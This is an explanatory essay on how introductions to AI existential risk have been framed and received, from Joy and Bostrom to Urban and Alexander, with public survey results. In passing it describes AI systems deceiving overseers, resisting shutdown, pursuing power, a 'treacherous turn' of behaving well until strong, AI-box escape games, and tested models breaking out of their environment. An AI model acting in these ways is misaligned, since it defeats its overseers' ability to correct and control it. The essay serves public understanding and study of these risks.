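# How introductory explanations of AI risk have been framed and received

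## What does an introduction to AI risk have to explain?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large harm. The gravest form is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2000, researchers, campaigners and journalists have produced essays, FAQs, talks and videos to explain to newcomers why anyone takes this possibility seriously. This is difficult because the worst of the danger lies in the future and the people who study it disagree widely about how likely it is. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to *Loss of control*, an introduction from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

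### The standard argument

Introductions differ in wording and in how many steps they count, but most of them rest on four claims.

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities at nearly every mental task, a level known as superintelligence. Companies are trying to build such systems, and nothing obvious halts progress at the human level. Programs that play chess and Go passed the best human players and kept improving.
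2. The goals of such a system may differ from those its makers intended, a fault called misalignment. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding some behaviour, and training can instil an aim that only resembles the intended one. One AI, trained to win a simple video-game race, learned to go for a coin that had always lain along the way, and it kept veering towards the coin when the coin lay off the route.
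3. A system with long-term goals would have reasons to gain power and to resist correction, almost whatever those goals were. Money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any project, and a shutdown helps with very few. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
4. People might be unable to stop it. A system more capable than its overseers could hide its aims or copy itself until nobody could correct it or switch it off, a situation called loss of control.

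None of this requires a machine that hates anyone or feels anything. *The Problem*, a long introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win. MIRI and 80,000 Hours draw conclusions of very different strength from much the same reasoning. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, while 80,000 Hours calls the argument "strong but not decisive".

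Some of that spread comes from arithmetic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument. It adds, for example, that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents and that losing power to them would amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆. Giving every premise 80% yields about 26%, and giving every premise 50% yields less than 2%. A reader can therefore consistently find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion, though the product covers only this one route to disaster.

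### Where newcomers stop

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked survey respondents whether they agreed and why, then sorted the written reasons of the 31.2% who disagreed. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems matter more, which does not dispute any step of the argument for AI risk. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. Fewer said that people would always control AI (8.8%) or that it was not capable of such harm (5%), often on the ground that a computer has no consciousness or emotions. Science fiction came up in 2.9% of answers. Respondents volunteered these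 reasons, so a low figure does not prove that few people hold the belief.

The "not yet" answers are now dated. One respondent was reassured that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take dictation. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, though few thought that AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to it. Just under half could correctly judge whether AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. An introduction therefore has to supply facts as well as reasoning.

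People who doubt that AI could escape human control often ask why we couldn't just unplug it. 80,000 Hours compares this to shutting down Google's services, which run on millions of servers in dozens of places and would be hard to shut down even without a program working to prevent it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects three arguments from the popular media, including a more developed form of this doubt called "checkpoints for intervention". It holds that people would get chances to step in before any catastrophe. MIRI replies that a superintelligent adversary would conceal its abilities until it could strike decisively. The disagreement depends on whether warning signs would appear while people could still act on them, and whether people would act.

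Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would seek power, which few of those survey answers addressed. Power would help an agent achieve many goals, but Thorstad argues that this does not show the agent would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because fairness, the law and the welfare of others also matter. The argument for AI risk further requires that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Known cases of misplaced goals, such as a game-playing agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests they opened, often involve very simple systems and fall far short of this. Thorstad adds that modern language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it declined on moral grounds.

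Defenders of the argument answer that understanding morality is different from caring about it. 80,000 Hours points out that a historian can explain how slave owners justified themselves without wanting to own slaves. That seems right, and it makes a chatbot's polite refusal weak evidence that its aims are good, since a system with bad aims and good sense would refuse too. But the reply shows only that the danger is possible. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no substantial evidence so far of AI systems developing dangerous power-seeking tendencies without prompting or manipulation. An introduction that presents this step as established goes beyond the evidence.

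### Dangers that the argument leaves out

The term "AI risk" often covers three other worries as well. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, which they can do with any capable system, even one that isn't misaligned. In AI-driven concentration of power, a company, government or small group uses AI to dominate everyone else. Better control over AI could make that worse, since a perfectly obedient system would do what its owner wants. Present harms are those that AI already causes or that people widely think it causes, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children, so explaining them requires no prediction about superintelligence.

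The public worries about all of these. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% called AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, 63% said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power, and 61% of mass unemployment. These similar figures could mean that respondents fear each danger equally or that they hardly distinguish between them. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who rank misuse higher may still worry about autonomous AI, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

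### Framing, and three ways to fail

Framing is the choice of what an explanation puts first, stresses, compares and leaves out. Take one claim, that companies are building AI which people may be unable to control, and open it in three ways:

- With extinction: "AI could kill everyone on Earth. Companies are trying to build systems smarter than any person, and nobody has a reliable way to control them."
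- With jobs: "Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Companies want systems that can do nearly all mental work, and nobody has a reliable way to control them."
- With a recent incident: "In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. Companies are building more powerful systems, and nobody has a reliable way to control them."

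The jobs figure is from a March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The last clause is the same each time, but the first sentence gives a reader who stops there a different idea of the subject. Comparisons matter too. Many of the objectors in Rethink Priorities' survey took issue with the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," which leaves open how bad that person thought it was.

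An explanation of AI risk can fail its readers in several ways. One is dismissal, in which readers reject the subject without weighing the argument, for instance as science fiction or marketing. Thorstad's paper weighs the argument step by step and finds it unconvincing, so it doesn't count as dismissal. Another failure is fatalism, in which readers accept that the danger is real but believe nothing can be done. Researchers who study fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat, pay close attention to efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can take part in it. A third failure is distortion, in which readers come away with a false picture of what AI is, what its critics claim or how sure anyone is.

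Fixing one failure can cause another. A writer who worries that readers will dismiss extinction as science fiction may write about jobs instead, and readers then conclude that AI risk means unemployment. Another, wanting to make the stakes clear, may state a 90% chance of extinction so forcefully that readers believe it and give up. MIRI guards against this by closing with a section on how governments could avert the catastrophe. But MIRI asks for an effective worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and readers may well doubt that one person can help bring that about.

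Real incidents carry a subtler risk, because they can mislead when retold without key details. 80,000 Hours opens with a story about Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from an AI system that should have had no way to send one. The story is true, which makes the danger hard to dismiss as fiction. The page also states that testers had instructed the system to get past its constraints and email Bowman. Someone who leaves that out when retelling the story makes it sound as if the system escaped on its own initiative.

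### How researchers measure reception

Audience figures such as view counts, sales and downloads are the easiest evidence to collect. They show how widely an explanation spread, but not who watched or read it, whether they finished it or what they believed afterwards. A misleading title can also inflate the figures.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience the same questions before and after a Harvard event where Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions and counterarguments from Kestin. Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a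 little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. But the study had no control group, so the rise could come from the arguments or partly from social pressure, which Kestin and Soares list as a limitation. The audience also doesn't represent the public, because its members chose to attend a talk about a book with that title and started with an average estimate of about even odds.

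Survey experiments deal with part of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, or none, and compare the groups. When they ask questions both before and after, they estimate a text's effect by subtracting the average change in the control group from the average change among the text's readers, which removes anything that affects both groups equally. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions, read a packet about an AI system and answered again. Some packets used human terms for the system and others avoided them. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet about severe societal risks to check that one reading session could shift views at all. Without such a check, a finding of no effect could mean either that the wording is harmless or that the test isn't sensitive enough. Even a good experiment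 usually measures attentive readers within minutes. Separate studies are needed to learn whether a change lasts, or would happen to someone scrolling past the same text on a phone.

MaxDiff is a survey method for ranking messages. Each person sees several small sets of messages and picks the strongest and weakest in each. In a common model, message i has a strength uᵢ, and the probability that someone picks it as strongest is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over every message in the set. Adding the same amount to every u leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the results can rank the messages but cannot show whether the top one persuaded anyone.

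Focus groups, in which a moderator talks at length with a handful of people, are a good way to learn which words confuse them and what they take a phrase like "loss of control" to mean. The groups are too small to show how common a view is among the public, and one confident talker can sway the rest.

Survey and interview results depend on the questions asked. YouGov once reworked a poll so that respondents did not have to assume AI could end humanity. The new version first asked how likely that was, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if respondents had not called the outcome impossible. Specific questions also reveal more than a general one about worry. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated nine statements before and after a reading. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability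 that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Most of the statements were based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews, so comparing the ratings can show which objections weakened after the reading.

A study's measure of success matters as much as its design. An introduction informs people if they can then say more accurately what the argument claims and where it is weak, persuades them if they come to agree, and mobilises them if they act. The Harvard survey measured persuasion. Respondents gave a probability, a level of confidence and a view on priorities, but no question checked whether they had understood the argument. Confidence rose most among those who had known little, which fits equally well with learning and with being persuaded without understanding the argument.

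*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages about AI risk could mobilise people. Among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to do so, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The tests reveal little about whether people find extinction credible. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because voters can care about an issue outside their top two, but a quarter of the electorate believed in the danger without making it a priority.

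## How did the first introductions, from 2000 to 2013, make the case?

The evidence for how readers received the first introductions to AI risk consists of replies, online comments and the writers' own recollections, which over-represent people with strong feelings. Nobody polled readers or tested the texts against a control group. Most of the writers came out of transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits, and they wrote largely for programmers, philosophers and one another. But the most famous early warning came from an engineer who disliked much of what transhumanists hoped for.

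### A warning in *Wired*

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) for fellow technologists. He began with his own change of mind. In a hotel bar in 1998, he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected argue that they were close.

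Joy then quotes a long passage about people growing so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He names its author only afterwards, as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had already shown the passage to friends and watched them as they found out who wrote it.

AI is one of three dangers in the essay, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Joy's main argument was that all three could produce things that copy themselves, whether robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines, while a bomb explodes only once. Small groups could build such things with knowledge alone, without a state's laboratories or rare materials. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He acknowledged that these technologies might bring cures and near immortality, but doubted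 that immortality was worth the risk. He proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up the most dangerous research and verify compliance much as it does for the ban on biological weapons.

Joy says little about misalignment. In the passages he quotes, people lose control to machines through dependence, a ruthless elite keeps control and disposes of everyone else, or robots outcompete humans for land and energy. None of these scenarios requires a machine with a faulty goal. Joy conveys the danger vividly but explains little about why an intelligent machine would do harm.

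Some of the people Joy talked to told him that the worries weren't new, and the computer designer Danny Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Brown and Duguid replied in print, granting that Joy was no Luddite but recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. That history is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts of either kind, but it doesn't show which new technologies are safe. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, covered the essay for a local newspaper under the line "Star Trek or Terminator?" The *Star Trek* comparison came partly from Joy, who had mentioned the Borg, the series' part-machine villains.

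### From hastening superintelligence to warning about it

MIRI, which now wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, started out trying to build it. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, told a transhumanist mailing list about *The Plan to Singularity*. "Singularity" was the list's word for the moment when smarter-than-human minds appear and people can no longer predict the future. He proposed to reach it through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. In July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), the aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. That assumption left little to warn newcomers about.

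The early web pages read like invitations. Nova (2004), in *The Singularity Institute*, copied what appears to be the Institute's own introduction. According to this text, humanity will soon be able to create smarter minds, through AI or by improving the brain, and these will create still smarter ones. The Institute describes itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", and the passage mentions no danger. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, listed the site's other pages, including an FAQ, twelve short introductions and "Why Small Donations Matter". The audience was evidently people who might join or give money.

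Yet in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky was already asking whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and he proposed a design for a benevolent one. This was a technical document for people who might build AI, and the Singularity Institute planned to take its message to them. The Foresight Institute's news item *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* quotes Yudkowsky on starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects.

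MIRI dates the Institute's change of course to around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong to think greater intelligence implied greater morality. The Institute's public wording took longer to change. Nova found the line about creating the Singularity in April 2004, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that the stated mission remained "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" through 2006. The two aims were compatible, since someone who fears an unfriendly superintelligence may want to build a friendly one first. By 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good had proposed this idea in 1965, arguing that a machine clever enough to improve its own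 design would become better at improving it and would soon far surpass human intelligence.

### Bostrom's promise of utopia

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wanted to make these ideas academically respectable. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and wrote its *Transhumanist FAQ* with input from more than fifty people. The *FAQ* introduced newcomers to superintelligence alongside life extension, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). It presented extinction as one of several worries about future technology.

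Bostrom (2003) offers the same mixture in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for a scholarly volume on decision-making in humans and machines. He began by defining superintelligence and listing how it would differ from earlier inventions, because he thought people went wrong by picturing it as a kind of person. Early in the paper, he described enormous benefits, including an end to ageing and disease and the revival of cryonics patients. The danger came from the same power, because a superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who interfered. Its designers' choice of top goal could therefore settle the whole future.

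Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would keep its top goal. An agent that wants X would see turning itself into one that wants Y as a mistake, because it would then stop working towards X. He offered this as reassurance, since a friendly superintelligence would have reason to remain friendly, but a wrong goal would be just as stable. Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, which he doubted that humans have. This limit matters more now that developers train their systems without writing such a goal into them.

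Despite his warning, he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason was that advanced nanotechnology might also destroy humanity, and a superintelligence could protect against it. Let s be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger, humanity survives with probability 1 − s. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the probability falls to (1 − n)(1 − s).

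This works only if s is the same in both cases. If n is 10% and the extra years let researchers cut s from 30% to 20%, waiting gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, against 70% for going first. These figures are invented, but they show that Bostrom's early case for speed and later calls for delay differ on how much safety the extra time would add.

### The paperclip example

Bostrom uses paperclips twice in his paper, first to show that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, and later to show what might happen if a well-meaning team made a mistake. The version below fills in details he left out.

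1. Programmers who intend no harm build a superintelligence and make an error in its goal system. Its only goal turns out to be making as many paperclips as possible.
2. That goal has no upper limit and gives no weight to people.
3. More paperclips require more metal, energy and factories, and the superintelligence is better than any human at obtaining them.
4. If anyone changed its goal, fewer paperclips would exist, so it resists.
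5. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into places for making paperclips. Humanity does not survive.

The paperclip example was meant to show that an AI could cause a catastrophe without hatred or rebellion, if it were very capable and had a goal that took no account of people. It also helped that paperclips are dull. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to give an AI this goal, and that it stirs none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning a war would.

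Dull objects are also easy to laugh at. A press article headed "Frankenstein's paperclips", which Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, called the scenario "apparently silly" before explaining its serious purpose. The article also had the AI "decide" to amass paperclips, whereas in Bostrom's paper its designers give it the wrong goal by accident. This small change suggests a wilful robot, which the example was meant to avoid.

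Another common retelling makes the story about obedience. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) has someone task the system with maximising paperclips, and treats the result as a machine doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted. Bostrom encouraged this reading, since in his 2014 book the AI manages a factory and receives the goal from its owners. But the literal-minded version invites the easy answer that a truly intelligent machine would know what people meant. Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, which declined to give everyone tumours for the sake of cancer research, is some evidence against this version. It is much weaker evidence against the 2003 version, where the system may understand its makers perfectly well and still have a different goal.

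Bostrom listed other ways to fail in the same few paragraphs. The creators might build a superintelligence that serves only them, or one that brings about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable but has lost something essential. Neither example became famous, though both are closer than paperclips to what many people now fear from AI.

### Chess robots and smiling faces

Bostrom had said little about why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would go after resources. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a general reason in a 2008 talk to AI researchers, transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He argued that many different goals would give a machine reason to acquire resources, survive, improve itself and keep its goal unchanged, an idea Bostrom later named instrumental convergence. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had discussed military robots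 and joked that some listeners might wish the subject were chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, simplified the argument further with the example of a robot that wants to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. His nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but adults had trouble with it. Omohundro had expected researchers to start discussing safe designs, but some stood up in his lectures, red in the face, and screamed at him.

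Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a calmer objection. A chess program searches through possible chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that space. Disabling the off switch isn't a chess move, so more computing power would make the program better at chess but would never lead it to disable the switch. This is correct for ordinary chess software, so the example that made Omohundro's argument simple enough for a child also gave experts a case in which the argument fails. But the objection doesn't apply to a system that can act in the world and represent its own shutdown as something that might happen. A software agent that can run commands on a computer is already partway to being such a system.

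Others doubted that a highly intelligent system could keep dangerous goals for long. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so very capable systems would tend towards it. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute on a similar belief, which he had since given up.

Yudkowsky's best-known introduction from this period, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, came out in 2008 as a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes, whose readers were used to thinking about asteroids and pandemics. He started with their mistakes about AI. In the opening of a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI "is that people conclude too early that they understand it". Much of the chapter tries to dispel human assumptions about minds before it turns to the positive factor in the title, the hope that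 a well-designed AI could help to deal with the other catastrophes in the book.

LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* retells an example that improves on paperclips because the goal sounds kind, so readers can see how a decent programmer might make the mistake. An AI that aims to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might reshape every human face or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. The wiki also gives an example unrelated to human welfare, in which an AI trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn all the matter it can reach into computers.

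Yudkowsky conceded that AI was the hardest risk in the book to discuss. Insurers' statistics can be used to estimate a small annual probability of an asteroid strike, but nothing comparable exists for AI. He concluded that this made AI more worrying. Without such statistics, nobody can rule out a catastrophe by calculation, but a high estimate is as unsupported as a low one, so a sceptical reader could fairly ask for something more. One such reader said in an online discussion that they had gone through all 44 pages looking for a clear argument that AI would be dangerous and found nothing much like one. The closest they could find was the passage about statistics.

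### Arguing without machines

These writers relied on imagined machines because no real one was close to what they feared. Bostrom mentioned Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, only to say that it was not a superintelligence because it was good at only one thing. Burden calls the last century's ideas purely speculative and finds that experimental work on AI safety grew mainly after 2014, once neural networks had given researchers something to study.

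The nearest thing to an experiment was Yudkowsky's "AI box" role-playing game, in which he played a superintelligence confined to a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release it. Timelines Wiki lists two games in 2002 and one in 2005, and in all three the gatekeeper let the AI out. Bostrom cited the first games as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could talk its way free. The evidence is very weak, because the gatekeepers were a few volunteers interested in the subject and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded them.

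A thought experiment can refute a general claim, such as that great intelligence guarantees good aims, by describing a coherent case in which it fails, but it cannot show how likely that case is. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized this gap in a reply to one of the Institute's early pages, "Why Work Toward the Singularity". He agreed that people could probably build machines smarter than themselves, but thought it was a mistake to confuse intelligence with work, as if a mind could solve problems by thinking alone. If progress also requires slow experiments in the physical world, a sudden leap to overwhelming power becomes much less plausible, though a slower loss of control does not.

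### "Straight out of science fiction"

Timelines Wiki describes the years from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, among the main early funders. Readers who came for a warning about AI found cryonics and immortality on the same page, and could easily think they were being asked to believe in all of it and reject the warning along with the rest. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to human survival, put Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, who had made the idea of the Singularity popular, on or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

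Vinge was a computer science professor as well as a novelist. In 2012 a reader asked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, to mention the professorship in his history of AI risk. The reader said this would help because people dismissed the subject as "straight out of science fiction". Nobody at the time measured how common that reaction was, and researchers studied the effect of science fiction only later. Another reader complained that the history treated Yudkowsky as a great historical figure when outsiders already accused his admirers of worshipping him.

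Muehlhauser wanted academic standing too. He criticised *Creating Friendly AI* for inventing its own vocabulary and citing hardly any earlier research, and he noted that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications on the way in 2012 than it had produced in the previous eleven years combined. Introductions often opened with Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. The word "Singularity" became an embarrassment. In a short introduction on his own site, Yudkowsky told readers to forget it because of its "unsavory connotations", and the Institute dropped it in 2013 when it took its present name.

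It is unclear how many outsiders the introductions had reached by 2010, when the charity evaluator GiveWell responded to supporters who kept asking about the Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) was written by someone who knew the issue only from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to the Institute's president. Reading the blogs took patience, because Yudkowsky's posts on both covered probability, quantum mechanics and ethics as well as AI.

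Muehlhauser tried to write a shorter introduction. Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* lists two of his introductions, a Singularity FAQ and *Facing the Singularity*. The second, a series of short essays for general readers, still began with how to think. An early essay explained why Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, is not rational. The series reached AI only after several more essays and ended with one called "Engineering Utopia". The FAQ was more direct. It defined an intelligence explosion, discussed how likely one was, and then covered the possible benefits and dangers and the problem of making an AI friendly, with academic references. In 2013 it became the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

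When Muehlhauser announced the first version in *Singularity FAQ*, a reader replied that every other sentence set off their "nitpick detector". In one of those sentences, Muehlhauser warned that an AI's eventual goal might be very hard to predict. The reader objected, "You don't predict goals, you make them a certain way." The objection was natural when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. Now that goals come out of training instead, Muehlhauser's warning looks more accurate than the objection.

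## How did the explanation reach a general audience between 2014 and 2022?

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense work of philosophy that became a *New York Times* best-seller. Most of its ideas had circulated for years among transhumanists and on the Singularity Institute's web pages. In a *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) credited Bostrom with bringing philosophical rigour to messy ideas from the margins of academia. Over the next eight years bloggers, campaigners and speakers carried the argument to people unlikely to read the book. Nearly all of them kept its central image of a machine that pursues whatever goal its makers gave it. Explanations that started from how developers actually build AI appeared only towards the end of the period.

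### A best-seller and its famous readers

Bostrom opened with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper before working out how to tame one. He then set out the arguments for an intelligence explosion and for instrumental convergence, and held that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He also explained that testing might not help, because a weak AI with bad goals does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He called this change of conduct the "treacherous turn". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that no amount of good behaviour could be evidence against the theory.

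Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. None of the three did AI research. According to Khatchadourian, the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work on AI. Researchers could point out that their systems were barely able to guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the technologist Jaron Lanier thought the dispute was really about religion.

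### Tim Urban's handwriting machine

In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay, illustrated with stick figures, on his blog, Wait But Why. He began with a game, asking how far back in time you would have to go to fetch someone who would die of shock at seeing the present. Urban called that much change a "Die Progress Unit" and estimated that it took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers but only about 12,000 after farming began, which prepares readers to expect the next unit soon. Gizmodo Australia reprinted the passage.

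In the second part (Wait But Why, 2015), Urban wrote at length about immortality, including Ray Kurzweil's hopes for tiny robots in the bloodstream and an end to ageing, before he turned to extinction and the "worst nightmare". He admitted that he had never understood how a robot could be dangerous, since he assumed people would build in safeguards or cut the power. He then told a story about Turry, a handwriting machine that a small company hopes to sell to firms that send marketing mail.

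Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and to keep improving. The company has a rule against connecting a self-teaching AI to the internet, but competitors are close behind, so the team connects Turry for an hour. A month later every human is dead, and within a year stacks of paper reading "We love our customers" cover the Earth.

Urban's version of the paperclip example adds people who have a commercial motive and break a safety rule, and readers can imagine having done the same. But Urban calls the machine "she" and says she "turned" Unfriendly, just after warning against thinking of AI in human terms.

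Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions since Kurzweil's book of the previous decade. He agreed with them in general but corrected them almost line by line. He wrote that an AI that seems to turn dangerous was dangerous all along and had only lacked the power to do harm, as Urban explained later in the essay. He also thought Urban understated how frightened the worried experts were, since many of them were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. In his view, Urban overstated agreement with the optimistic view too, because most AI scientists would say that Kurzweil's future obviously couldn't happen.

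A more fundamental correction concerned Urban's claim that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". Muehlhauser replied that most AI systems of the day had no overall goal. Siri, for example, seemed to follow a long list of rules for responding to different requests. He expected goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Urban had presented this forecast about future machines as a fact about present ones.

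Urban also gave a date for superintelligence that his evidence did not support. He took a survey in which the median expert put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, added 20 years for the step to superintelligence, and presented 2060 as the median expert's view. He said the 20 years were his own estimate, but a reader who remembers only the date could mistake it for a survey finding.

None of this hurt the essay's standing. In *Wait But Why*, a short notice for the Future of Life Institute, Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson". Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented under Muehlhauser's corrections that Urban had come much closer to getting the subject right than almost anyone else writing for that audience.

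### Alexander's FAQ, question by question

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a plainer introduction the following year. Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, loosely adapted Bostrom's book into a chain of objections, each raised in the voice of a doubtful reader. He defines superintelligence in two sentences and goes straight to the complaint that it sounds like science fiction. From there he asks, in order:

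1. Isn't it early to worry, when AIs aren't as smart as rats?
2. Why would a sudden rise in AI ability be dangerous?
3. Why would a superintelligence be hostile?
4. Aren't there easy ways to prevent the problem?
5. What should people do about it?

The order matters because each answer depends on the one before. But a reader who stops early will have learned how powerful the machine is but not why it would do any harm.

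Alexander answers the complaint that AI risk is science fiction by quoting Hawking, Gates and Musk, along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook. He adds that Google paid $400 million for DeepMind and promised to set up an ethics board. This is a fair reply to "Do people think about this in the real world?", but it is weak evidence that the people he quotes are right, and only Legg and Russell had worked on AI. One reader asked Alexander to add a question about why very smart people in high places say there is no problem.

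To explain why the danger might arrive suddenly, Alexander invents an intelligence scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gain two points a year, people have fifty years to prepare while computers go from the average person's score to Einstein's. He then considers a different scale. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from early rat-like animals to chimps but only five million from chimps to humans, so perhaps chimps belong at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On that scale, people would have one year instead of fifty. The conclusion depends entirely on how the scores are assigned, and Alexander offers it as a possibility.

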